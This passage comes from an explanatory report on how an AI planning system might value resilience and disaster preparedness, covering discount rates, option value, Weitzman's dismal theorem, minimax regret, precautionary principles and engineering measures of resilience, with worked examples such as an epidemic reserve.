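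- Financial markets suggest 1.9%. British shares are expected to return about 5 percentage points more than safe bonds, and the average public project has a beta of 0.4 to 0.5 measured against the stock market.
- The median answer in the survey was 0.7%, but individual answers were far apart. One respondent wanted at least 6%, and another wanted less than 1%.

The chosen 1% is a compromise between these, and it is close to the 1.1% premium used by the White House budget office (OMB). OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) set the risk-free rate at 2.0%, and officials there multiplied a market premium of 2.5% by 0.45 to get the 1.1%. Australia and Canada use a total rate of 7% because they assume a public project is as risky as an average private investment.

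For AI planners that prepare for disasters, the most important recommendation is a separate discount rate for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe shocks and pay off most when the economy is doing worst. Freeman and Groom give pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks as examples. For these projects they change the premium from 1% to −0.5%, which lowers the rate to 1.5%. They argue that the standard rate can badly undervalue such projects, and that economists have long used the same reasoning to justify spending on climate change.

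Both rates fall for distant benefits. Freeman and Groom tested several models on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. Uncertainty about whether growth will settle at a permanently lower level, as many of the people they surveyed expect, does justify a decline. For benefits more than 125 years away, they would replace discount rates with a full analysis of welfare, because tiny errors in the rate then make an enormous difference.

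The Treasury has adopted at least part of this. Parashuraman reported for Reuters in September 2026 that the standard rate would fall to 3%, and the University of York (2026) announced in November that ministers had accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. HM Treasury's web page *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) lists the formal response, and the Treasury updated the Green Book on 28 October. A search did not find the text of either document, so we could not confirm whether the Treasury adopted the 1.5% rate.

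### The epidemic reserve at the new rates

Each rate in the table below applies only to the years in its column, so a benefit in year 50 is discounted for 30 years at one rate and 20 years at the next. The risk-free row is included to show how much of the difference comes from each premium. Freeman and Groom do not recommend using risk-free rates for any class of project.

| Schedule | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | £10bn in year 50 is worth today |
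|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former Green Book | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £2.0bn |
| Recommended, standard projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £2.5bn |
| Recommended, risk-free part only | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.25% | £4.1bn |
| Recommended, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £5.2bn |

The reserve costs £4bn, so the planner should build it when using the social insurance rates but not when using the standard ones. The chance of an epidemic would have to be about 16% to justify the reserve at the standard rates, but only 8% at the social insurance rates.

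Removing the 1% premium raises the value from £2.5bn to £4.1bn, which is most of the increase. This step assumes only that the reserve's benefits do not rise and fall with the economy. The further rise to £5.2bn requires a stronger assumption. If consumption in year 50 has two possible levels, one with an epidemic and one without, this further rise is the correct size when the epidemic makes people about 20% poorer.

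If national consumption were £2tn a year, a £100bn epidemic would cause a 5% loss, and the correct value of the reserve would be only about £4.2bn. The value would be higher if the epidemic also caused a deep recession that the reserve could not prevent. The reserve is worth more than it costs in both cases, but only just without the recession, and a planner that applied the 1.5% rate without checking would also approve a similar reserve costing £5bn.

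### Counting the same protection twice

A planner can account for risk by adjusting the benefits or by adjusting the discount rate. Freeman and Groom point out that the two methods can give the same present value. A planner who uses both may count the same risk twice.

Double counting is easy to do by accident. An AI planner will often simulate thousands of possible futures, some with disasters, and score each one with a curved utility function (one in which μ is above zero). The simulation already gives extra weight to whatever the reserve saves. If a programmer reads that pandemic preparedness qualifies for a 1.5% rate and enters that rate as well, the planner rewards the same protection twice.

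For an epidemic severe enough to justify the −0.5% premium, weighting the saving for people's poverty and then discounting at the risk-free rates gives the correct value of £5.2bn. Discounting the weighted saving at the social insurance rates instead gives £6.7bn. A planner using the higher figure would spend £6bn on the reserve, giving up £6bn of treatment for something worth £5.2bn.

The right discount rate therefore depends on what the planner adds up:

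| What the planner adds up | Rate to use |
|---|---|
| Pounds, averaged over the possible futures | Social insurance schedule, starting at 1.5% |
| Pounds, weighted by how poor people are in each future compared with the average future at that date | Risk-free schedule, starting at 2% |
| Welfare from a curved utility function, with growth and disasters both simulated | δ alone, 0.5% |

With yearly steps, the last row corresponds to a discount factor γ of about 0.995. It is the natural choice for a Markov decision process that simulates the disasters and uses welfare as its reward.

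A planner can also leave the value of insurance out of its calculation altogether. If it simulates only ordinary years, or minimises average losses in pounds, and then discounts at 3%, it values a reserve as it would a motorway, adding nothing for the protection the reserve gives in bad years. This is probably the more common mistake, because a plain sum of costs is the simplest objective to program.

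The growth forecast can also lead a planner to count disaster risk twice. In the invented economy with a 1% yearly chance of disaster, two thirds of the fall in the risk-free rate came from lower average growth. If the planner's g is an average over a long record that includes wars and depressions, it already reflects this part, and the planner should subtract only the remaining third.

American guidance offers a way to avoid some of these errors. OMB generally preferred that agencies convert risky benefits into certain ones of equal value and then discount them at a fixed rate. This also lets people check an AI planner's adjustment for each disaster, because the adjustment appears in the list of benefits instead of being hidden in the discount rate.

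### Betas, eligibility and very large projects

Under the theory, each project needs its own premium, but hardly anybody has measured the betas of public projects. Freeman and Groom admit that good British evidence is lacking. Their figure of 0.4 to 0.5 relies partly on companies in similar industries, such as hospitals and utilities, and on two investment trusts that own schools, hospitals and public offices. These data show how owners' returns move with the stock market, but the theory is about how benefits to patients or pupils move with national consumption. For an epidemic reserve, there is no comparable company.

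Freeman and Groom reply that measuring a beta for each project would take disproportionate effort for most small and medium-sized ones. They would use 1% for nearly everything, allow exceptions where a department has solid evidence, and keep the question under review. They add that officials in countries with a schedule of betas have often not used it, even in departments that would have gained from a lower rate. The effort is less of an obstacle for an AI planner, which could estimate how each project performs across its simulated futures. But those estimates would be only as good as the simulation, which would be hard to test because few economies have had enough disasters.

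Using two rates also creates a sharp boundary. If the Treasury accepts a project as social insurance, a benefit in year 50 doubles in value, so every department has a reason to describe its projects that way. A neutral project, with a beta of zero, should in theory get 2%, but it gets the standard 3% unless someone argues for an exception. Freeman and Groom would reserve the lower rate for "severe downside systemic risks to society" and require the Treasury's consent to use it. They accept some inaccuracy in return for rules that departments can apply consistently.

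The insurance argument is less clear-cut even for their leading example, pandemic preparedness, because much of the benefit is to health. Freeman and Groom recommend converting health into money in each period and then discounting it at the same rate as other benefits. They suggest as a default that the money value of health could rise about as fast as incomes have been assumed to. If it also falls in proportion when incomes fall, then halving people's income halves the money value of a year of healthy life, while each pound counts 2.4 times as much. The year of life then has 1.2 times its usual weight, so most of the insurance value disappears. Whether this happens depends on how the value of health responds to income, which Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to study further.

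A beta can also miss a disaster that ruins some people but has little effect on the national total. If a flood halves incomes in one town, national consumption barely changes, so a flood defence there looks no better than neutral. Yet the people in the town need each pound 2.4 times as much as they did before. Freeman and Groom would handle this with welfare weights, which multiply benefits to poorer people by a factor based on the same μ, but they say that government analysts use these weights inconsistently. An AI planner could avoid the problem by simulating the incomes of different groups instead of a single national average.

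Another difficulty is that the premium is constant. At −0.5% a year, it increases the value of a benefit by 5% if the benefit is 10 years away, by 28% at 50 years and by 64% at 100. But how much people need a pound during an epidemic depends on how poor they are at the time, not on how long ago the planner acted. The social insurance rate is therefore likely to undervalue protection against a severe disaster next year, and may overvalue protection against a mild one in a century. Freeman and Groom know that premiums can vary with the horizon, as they do in some of their own models. They kept the premium constant because the same economic forces also change the expected benefits, and they thought adjusting both would be too hard with the available evidence.

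The method does not work for very large projects, because a discount rate is valid only for projects too small to change how rich people are. If a programme completely prevented a disaster that would halve consumption, the first pound saved would be worth 2.4 times a normal pound, but the last would be worth only a normal pound, because people would no longer be poor by then. The average is about 1.5, so a planner that multiplied the whole saving by 2.4 would overstate the benefit by more than half.

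Freeman and Groom agree, and recommend that the Treasury calculate the full effect on welfare for the largest and most complex projects. For irreversible losses, such as the extinction of a species, they recommend methods that value keeping options open. An AI planner that scores whole futures with a curved utility function already performs this welfare calculation, at least in outline, so it may not need a social insurance rate for the decisions where resilience matters most.

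The planner would still need to know how likely the disasters are and how bad they would be. Freeman and Groom give a plausible range of −1% to 0% for the rare-disaster adjustment alone, even for a country with two centuries of consumption data. For a danger without precedent, such as an engineered pathogen, the planner might have no probability to use.

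## Precaution when probabilities are unknown

Nobody can estimate from past records how likely an engineered pathogen is to cause an epidemic. Economists use the term deep uncertainty for cases like this, where people do not know the probabilities of the outcomes or cannot agree on them. A planner that maximises expected welfare still needs a probability, so somebody has to supply one, and the decision may depend almost entirely on that guess. At the discount rates recommended for standard projects, the £4bn epidemic reserve is worth building only if the chance of an epidemic is above about 16%. If reasonable guesses run from 0.1% to 20%, the planner will confidently recommend either building the reserve or not building it, depending on which guess the programmer entered. The two possible mistakes are also unequal, because an unneeded reserve wastes £4bn, while a missing one cannot be built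 once the epidemic has started.

The need for precaution when probabilities are unknown is the strongest case against relying on expected values, but people often support it with largely unrelated arguments. Some want to keep choices open until more information arrives. Others think the worst outcomes are so bad that they outweigh every other consideration. A third group proposes decision rules that need no probabilities, and a fourth appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious threat can justify action before anyone has proved it is real.

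### Keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and separate work by the economist Claude Henry showed that, when useful information is on its way, an irreversible action has a drawback that is easy to overlook. Suppose a health service owns an idle vaccine factory. If it demolishes the factory, the land will earn £3m over the next ten years and £10m over the following ten. If it keeps the factory, it will earn nothing in the first decade. In the second, the factory will be worth £30m if a certain animal virus has begun to spread between people, which has a one-in-four chance, and nothing otherwise.

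| Plan | First decade | Second decade (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demolish now | £3m | £10m | £13m |
| Keep for both decades | £0 | £7.5m | £7.5m |
| Keep, then demolish whatever happens | £0 | £10m | £10m |
| Keep, then decide after learning about the virus | £0 | £15m | £15m |

A planner that fixes its whole plan today should demolish the factory, but one that can wait to learn whether the virus spreads should keep it. It can then use the factory if the virus spreads (a 25% chance of £30m) and the land if it doesn't (a 75% chance of £10m). The option value is £5m, the difference between the last two rows, so the planner should keep the factory unless the land would earn more than £5m in the first decade.

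This example does not depend on risk aversion. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove the general result for an all-or-nothing choice. Their proof uses the fact that choosing the best action in each case is, on average, at least as good as choosing a single action for all cases. They illustrate it with a wild relative of maize from Jalisco, Mexico, which is immune to several major viruses and might be bred into a crop that regrows every year. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.1bn and that of preserving it at $0.8bn. Preservation still has an option value of $0.33bn, so developers should wait unless the immediate gain from building is larger than that.

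Option value is therefore a reason to calculate expected values properly, and calculating it still requires the one-in-four chance. A Markov decision process includes option value automatically if the state records what the planner has learned and the planner can change course. A planner that commits to a fixed schedule at the start leaves it out.

The argument also depends on how people get the information. In an earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann point out that the original argument assumed people would learn about the consequences of development whether or not they went ahead with it. If building a small flood barrier is the only way to find out whether one works, the value of information favours building it.

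Precautions can be irreversible too. According to guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, money spent on specialised equipment often cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait before buying it. In the case of the epidemic reserve, suppose that in ten years scientists will know for certain whether the epidemic is coming in year 50, and that a reserve will still cost £4bn and work just as well. At the standard rates, building now loses £1.5bn on average, while waiting and building only if necessary gains £2.2bn. Even at the social insurance rates, where building now gains £1.2bn, waiting gains £4.9bn. But waiting could be disastrous if the epidemic might come within the ten years, so whether option value favours precaution depends on whether the information will arrive before the danger.

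### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued that unlikely catastrophes can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers a society that consumes 1 now and an uncertain amount C in about two centuries. Let Y be the natural logarithm of C, so that Y is negative if people become poorer. The amount of consumption worth giving up now for one more certain unit later is

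E[ e^(−μY) ] / (1 + δ)

where δ covers the whole period and μ, as before, is the elasticity of marginal utility. If Y follows a bell curve with a known spread, this is an ordinary finite number. Weitzman supposes instead that nobody knows the spread, and that people estimate it from a limited number of observations without ruling out any value in advance. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a distribution with a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. The need for an extra unit of consumption, e^(−μY), rises exponentially as Y falls, which is faster than the probability shrinks. The average is therefore infinite.

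Taken literally, the dismal theorem means that society should give up everything it has to secure a little more consumption in the future, whatever its discount rate. More data would not change this, because extreme disasters are too rare for any finite record to show how likely they are. The theorem assumes that the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that no upper limit on the possible damage is known in advance.

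Weitzman guessed that there was a 5% chance of the climate eventually warming by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of it warming by more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". That uncertainty is part of the argument, because extreme outcomes matter more when their probabilities are harder to estimate.

William Nordhaus (2010) raises several objections in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. He first shows that a fat tail alone is not enough for the theorem, which also requires utility to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility function would spend $10tn to deflect an asteroid with any chance of hitting Earth, even one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus would treat near-zero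 consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

In the draft, Nordhaus also checks whether real economic disasters have the kind of tails the theorem requires. He looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Large falls were common, but their frequency dropped quickly with size. He concludes that the theorem would apply to such a distribution only if μ were at least 4, though his estimates put the threshold nearer 3. Both figures are well above the 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but weaker evidence about a catastrophe that affects every country at once, because the countries in Nordhaus's records could trade with others that were still functioning.

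Another objection is that physics may limit the damage. Nordhaus used ice cores covering 400,000 years to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 12°C at most, and Christopher Costello and colleagues proved that such a limit removes the infinite result. Weitzman had already answered that even if a law of physics capped the temperature, nobody knows how much harm such temperatures would do, so the loss of welfare would still have no limit for practical purposes.

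Nordhaus's most important objection for an AI planner is that the theorem does not include policies. If every available policy leaves some chance of an infinite loss, they all have the same expected value and the planner cannot rank them. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect the choice between policies, however terrible they were.

Even if the expected loss is infinite, a planner would get a finite estimate, because it would average over a finite number of simulated futures. That estimate would tend to grow as the planner ran more simulations and came across worse disasters, so two programmers with the same objective could get different policies if one had a faster computer.

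Weitzman's own solution was to put a finite value on avoiding the collapse of civilisation, much as health economists do for preventing a death. The planner can then reach a decision, but it may depend heavily on that value and on whether the simulations include enough extreme cases. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. Nordhaus's criticism weakens those ideas but does not refute them. The loss is probably finite, but a planner that ignores the tail may leave out most of it.

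### Faster growth against a risk of extinction

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. Such AI might raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, or might kill everyone. Published guesses at the probability of extinction run from below 0.01% to above 95%, so Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest risk that a planner acting for humanity should accept, rather than choosing one of these guesses. The value given to extinction determines this threshold. Calculating a threshold is a sensible way to handle deep uncertainty, because people who cannot agree on a probability may still agree that it is above or below the threshold.

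With a discount rate of 3% on welfare, and with extinction coming immediately if it comes at all, the threshold depends almost entirely on μ:

| μ | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When μ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, however much people consume. People already near it would gain little from enormous wealth but could lose almost everything. When μ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, so a rich enough future can outweigh a large chance of having no future.

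A more patient planner sometimes accepts more risk. With μ = 1, reducing the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%, because the planner gives more weight to centuries of rapid growth.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a μ of 1.5 and conclude that a planner should reject such AI unless it is almost completely safe. But the 0.28% threshold also depends on how close people already are to the ceiling. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level at which life has zero value, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. If people consume only 100 times that level, the same formula gives a threshold of about 6%. This is still below many of the published guesses, but it is more than 20 times as high as 0.28%. The difference comes from a judgement about the level of consumption at which life has zero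 value.

### Rules that need no probabilities

Maximin is the simplest way to decide without probabilities. The planner picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Under minimax regret, the planner works out how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

Conditional value at risk uses probabilities, although it is often grouped with these rules. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. A planner that minimises it ignores outcomes in all other cases.

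The rules can differ widely on how much a reserve is worth. An epidemic in year 50 would cost £100bn, which has a present value of £25.1bn at the standard discount rates. The table shows the most a planner would pay today, under each rule, for a reserve that prevents the whole loss.

| Rule | 10% chance of an epidemic | 0.1% chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | £2.5bn | £0.03bn |
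| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% of cases | £25.1bn | £0.25bn |
| Minimax regret | £12.6bn | £12.6bn |
| Maximin | £25.1bn | £25.1bn |

Under maximin, the planner would pay almost £25.1bn to avoid a loss of £25.1bn, however unlikely the loss was. Minimax regret is less extreme because it also counts the money wasted if no epidemic comes.

At the actual price of £4bn, the regrets are as follows.

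| | Epidemic | No epidemic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the reserve | £0 | £4bn | £4bn |
| Do not build it | £21bn | £0 | £21bn |

The planner builds, although at a 10% chance the reserve costs £1.5bn more than its expected saving. (If it could build part of the reserve for a proportionate share of the protection, it would build 84%, because the two regrets are then equal at £3.4bn.)

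The planner would also build if the chance of an epidemic were 0.1%, giving up £4bn of treatment for an expected saving of £25m, or £160 for every £1 saved. If people really know that the chance is 0.1%, this is clearly a defect, because the planner ignores the most important fact about the decision. The defect grows when a planner makes many such decisions. Faced with a thousand independent dangers like this one, it would spend £4tn to prevent, on average, a single £100bn loss.

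If nobody knows the probability, the objection is weaker, because the 0.1% is only a guess. But people usually know something. If they agree that the chance is between 0.1% and 20%, the planner can apply minimax regret to that range, comparing expected costs at each probability. If the true chance is 0.1%, building costs £4bn more than not building. If it is 20%, not building costs £1bn more than building. The planner therefore doesn't build the reserve, and would do so only if the chance might be as high as about 32%. The apparent case for precaution came from treating every probability from zero to one as possible.

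Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the planner rejects can change its choice between the others. This matters particularly for an AI planner that draws up its own list of options. Suppose it finds a third plan that would gain £18bn if no epidemic came and lose £100bn in today's money if one did. The planner would reject this plan, whose largest regret is £96bn. But the plan raises the regret of both other options when no epidemic comes, to £22bn for building the reserve and £18bn for not building it. The largest regret from not building is still £21bn, which is now less than the largest regret from building, so the planner decides against the reserve.

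### Minimax regret and climate policy

In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) give the most detailed application to the discounting dispute. They argue that a planner should not choose a single discount rate, because the disagreement is partly ethical and research cannot settle it. The planner should instead accept that several rates may be appropriate and look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them.

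The researchers combined six climate models, which predict different amounts of warming from the same emissions, with seven discount rates from 1% to 7%. Each of the 42 combinations is a possible state of the world. For each one, they calculated the schedule of emissions cuts that minimises the total cost of cuts and climate damage. They then added a policy of no cuts and tested all 43 policies in each of the 42 states.

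Under all nine combinations of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming, the policy with the smallest maximum regret was one designed for a 2% discount rate. In seven of the nine, the policy kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model was correct. That result depends on people eventually removing more carbon from the air than they emit, on a scale that DeCanio and colleagues call highly speculative.

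The rate is low because cutting emissions too much wastes some money, while cutting them too little allows damage to build up for centuries. A planner that discounts at 1% counts nearly all of that damage. With middling assumptions, the chosen policy has a maximum regret of 0.27 in the study's units, compared with 2.9 for a policy designed for the same climate model and a 5% rate, and 44 for doing nothing.

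The result therefore depends on including 1% in the range. Every policy designed for a rate of 3% or more does worst when 1% is correct. Removing the 1% cases from the regrets that DeCanio and colleagues published for their middling assumptions makes a policy designed for 3% the best. They chose 1% as the lower limit partly to approximate a rate of zero, at which their model has no solution. Replacing a single rate with a range shifts the dispute to where the range should begin and end, and the planner may never use most of the values in between.

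Comparing regrets across discount rates is also questionable. A loss of £1 a year for ever has a present value of £100 at 1% and about £14 at 7%, so the same yearly loss produces a much larger regret when the rate is low. Someone who believes in 7% could fairly object that the method gives more weight to regrets calculated at lower rates. The planner in the study also commits to a full schedule at the start, which rules out any benefit from learning. The study is a persuasive argument for preparing more than Nordhaus's rates would justify, but it is less convincing as a reason to use exactly 2%. A planner working on epidemics or water pipes would have to repeat the calculation, because its mistakes would cause different losses.

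### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is older and vaguer than these rules. Its weak versions hold only that a lack of proof does not justify ignoring a serious threat, and hardly anyone disagrees. Stronger versions require action against any serious threat until someone shows it is not real.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks of their own, so a strong version of the principle, applied consistently, would forbid every option, including doing nothing. Diverting £4bn from treatment to an epidemic reserve will almost certainly harm some patients, but failing to divert it may leave many more people unprotected. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. An AI planner would have the same problem if its programmer listed epidemics as a threat to guard against but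 treated cancelled operations as an ordinary downside.

Defenders have responded by limiting when the principle applies. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin only under conditions adapted from John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and face alternatives with outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner also requires the threats to be realistic, so that nobody has to prepare for every imaginable disaster. The epidemic reserve would not meet these conditions if experts were confident that the chance was 0.1%. It might not meet them even if experts had no idea of the chance, because people would care a good deal about losing £4bn of treatment.

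Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, argued in a 2015 book that the strength of a precaution should match how serious and how plausible the threat is. He answers Sunstein's objection by requiring consistency, which means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it because of its side effects. If several precautions pass, people should prefer the one that costs less. Suppose the principle applies to any scientifically plausible threat of at least 100,000 deaths. An epidemic might qualify, and the loss of £4bn of treatment probably would not, so the reserve would pass. If the threshold were 1,000 deaths, both might qualify, in which case the reserve would fail.

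Steel's version therefore avoids paralysis, but someone must choose the threshold for the planner, and a small change in it can reverse the decision. Sunstein's position is close to Steel's, since he accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

Another argument for caution rests on concern for the distant future. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, study a planner that looks extremely far ahead relative to the time between its decisions. One example is a fishery where mistakes in counting or catching the fish could wipe out the stock. They show that if some policy avoids extinction and still provides a worthwhile catch on average, no policy that leads to extinction within a finite time can be best. The planner also values research into possible harms and the ability to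 reverse its decisions.

This gives a reason for precaution that does not depend on fear or on picking a threshold. But in the limiting case, the planner gives no weight to any finite number of years. It would be indifferent between a good century and a miserable one if everything afterwards were the same, and would accept any burden on people alive today for the slightest permanent improvement.

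## Protecting the capacity to recover

Every rule for deciding without probabilities requires a list of what might happen. Minimax regret compares options across listed outcomes, and a precautionary rule requires an identified threat. Some ecologists and engineers worry more about shocks that nobody has listed. They want the planner to preserve capacities that help in many kinds of emergency, such as trained staff, spare equipment and the freedom to change plans. The planner would then give resilience separate weight, which economists do not do when they treat it as insurance and price it through the discount rate.

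### Speed of return and size of shock

In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, the ecologist Holling (1996) distinguishes two properties that people call "resilience." Engineering resilience is how strongly a system resists disturbance and how fast it returns to normal. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance it can absorb before it turns into a different kind of system. A ball in a valley illustrates the difference. Steep sides bring the ball back quickly, but if the valley is also shallow, a moderate push will send it over the ridge into the next valley.

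Managers can improve the first property while damaging the second. On the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds used to graze intensely for short periods and then move on. Their grazing kept a balance between productive grasses that die in droughts and deep-rooted grasses that survive them. Ranchers replaced the herds with a steady, moderate number of cattle, and the productive grasses took over. The land yielded more for a while, but it could no longer withstand a drought. Woody shrubs could suddenly replace the grass, often permanently.

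A planner rewarded for yearly beef production would make the same choice as the ranchers. Adding droughts to its model would help only if the model also included the mix of grasses in each pasture, because two pastures with the same yield today can respond to a drought in opposite ways.

Holling found the same pattern in forests and fisheries. In eastern Canada, insecticide held back the spruce budworm in the 1950s and 1960s and protected the pulp industry. More mills opened, and the forest became vulnerable to a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. Holling concluded that reducing the variability of a living system inevitably makes the controlled part less resilient. To test this further, Holling compared the ranges of body temperature that animals can survive. The range is about 40°C for cold-blooded animals on land, 30°C for those in water, where temperatures vary less, and 20°C for birds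 and mammals, which regulate their temperature tightly.

"Inevitably" is too strong for this evidence. Holling studied cases that had gone wrong and didn't count the managed systems that stayed productive, and the three groups of animals differ in many other ways. Holling also points out that birds and mammals have flourished, although they use about ten times as much energy as cold-blooded animals. The cases do show that a long record of steady output is poor evidence that a system can survive a shock.

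### What a resilient organisation can do

Resilience engineering applies similar ideas to hospitals, airlines and power companies. Erik Hollnagel, one of its founders, looks for four abilities: responding to events, monitoring what is happening, anticipating threats and learning from experience. Hollnagel (2010) argues that an organisation lacking any one of them is not resilient, even if it excels at the others. A health service with full warehouses but no way to detect an outbreak would fail this test.

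That requirement rules out the simplest way of scoring resilience, in which inspectors mark each ability out of 10 and the planner adds up the marks. A service with marks of 10, 10, 10 and 0 would get 30 and one with four marks of 7 would get 28, so the planner would prefer the first, which Hollnagel would call fragile. Scoring by the lowest mark would avoid this. Counting accidents would not work either. *RAG*, a chapter on a method for assessing the four abilities, defines resilience as something a system does, which a tally of past outcomes cannot measure.

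The engineer David Woods sorted the many uses of the word into four groups. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, lists rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and the ability to keep adapting as conditions change. Eisenberg, in *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, gives an example of each from power grids:

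| Meaning | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | returns to its previous function | crews that repair lines quickly |
| Robustness | keeps working through an expected shock | poles made of composite materials |
| Graceful extensibility | stretches to meet a need nobody foresaw | backup generators |
| Sustained adaptability | changes to support new functions | microgrids, small networks that can support new uses |

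Withstanding damage and recovering from it can be conflicting goals. Composite poles survive more storms than wooden ones, but they cost more and are harder to restore after a failure. An instruction to maximise resilience is therefore ambiguous until someone says which goal is meant.

Graceful extensibility is the opposite of brittleness, the tendency of a system to collapse suddenly when events push it past its limits. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, recommends watching for saturation, the point at which current demands have used up a system's capacity to respond. A hospital with 95 of its 100 beds full may treat its patients well, yet a coach crash could overwhelm it. Its current performance reveals little about this danger, which depends on how much spare capacity it has compared with what upcoming events may require.

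Woods adds that organisations are usually more brittle than the people in charge believe, because staff spot bottlenecks and improvise around them without being noticed. Managers who don't see this work can easily cut the time and people it depends on. An AI planner would be even more likely to do so if its data recorded an experienced nurse's spare hour as idle time. The evidence for these claims is mainly case studies of emergency rooms, military surprises and accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. These explain convincingly how systems fail, but a planner can't use them to work out how many spare beds to keep.

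### How optimising for expected shocks creates fragility

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, use a model of forest fires to show how good design can make a system fragile. The forest is a square grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one site. If that site holds a tree, the fire burns it and every tree connected to it through neighbouring trees. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might land.

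If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until they form one large connected cluster, after which a single spark can destroy most of the forest. Carlson and Doyle showed that a designer can do much better. They made sparks most likely in one corner, then added trees one at a time, always at the site that raised the expected yield most. This produced a dense forest with a yield above 0.9. Lines of empty sites divided it into small patches where sparks were common and large patches where they were rare.

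This forest is fragile in two ways. One misplaced tree in a firebreak lets a fire through to the next patch. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones, because the large patches cover most of the ground. Carlson and Doyle use the term "highly optimized tolerance" for systems that perform well and withstand expected shocks but are extremely sensitive to others.

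To see the size of the trade-off, suppose that 90% of sparks land in the northern half of a forest. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) gives a formula for the best patch sizes, which makes the southern patches about 4.3 times as large as the northern ones. If a northern patch covers 1% of the forest, the average losses are as follows.

| Design | Sparks land as forecast | North and south swap |
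|---|---|---|
| Firebreaks placed for the forecast | 1.3% burns | 4.0% burns |
| Same length of firebreaks, spaced evenly | 1.8% burns | 1.8% burns |

Designing for the forecast does half a percentage point better than even spacing if the forecast is right, and more than two points worse if it is wrong. Even spacing is the better of the two designs whenever the chance of a swap is above about 18%.

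The fragility in the model comes from optimising for a single pattern of sparks, so the model does not show that all optimisation causes fragility. A planner that allowed for several patterns would place its firebreaks differently. Carlson and Doyle say that a system can be made robust to design flaws, or to several sparks at once, by giving up some yield. They also stress that the model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". Newman and colleagues note that, as fire size increases, the largest fires become rare much faster in the model than in reality.

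Newman and colleagues also found that the frequent huge fires in the model depend on a planner that maximizes only average yield. They gave the planner a curved utility function, so that each further loss counted more than the last. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, a risk-neutral design had an average yield of 0.904. Moderate risk aversion reduced this to 0.900 and stronger risk aversion to 0.888, while making the largest fires much rarer and eliminating total loss. The most cautious design gave up less than 2% of the yield, although they warn that the loss of yield could be larger in other models.

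This result supports the economists who treat resilience as insurance, because ordinary risk aversion removes much of the danger even if the planner places no separate value on resilience. But it covers only fires the planner expected. Newman and colleagues conjecture that smaller patches would also limit the damage from faulty firebreaks and unexpected sparks, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

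### Measuring what a shock costs

Engineers often measure resilience by the service that people lose. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and co-authors, who were studying earthquakes, proposed the area between full performance and actual performance over time:

Loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

Here Q(t) is the percentage of normal service at time t, and the integral runs from the shock until full recovery. Suppose an earthquake cuts a city's water service to 40%, and engineers restore it at a steady rate over 24 months. The integral is the area of a triangle 60 points high and 24 months long, so the loss is ½ × 60 × 24 = 720 percentage-point-months. If stronger pipes and better-prepared crews had kept service from falling below 70% and shortened the recovery to 10 months, the loss would have been ½ × 30 × 10 = 150.

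The planner can use this measure to compare preparation before the shock with repair after it. Halving either the initial fall or the recovery time would reduce the loss from 720 to 360, so the planner could choose whichever was cheaper.

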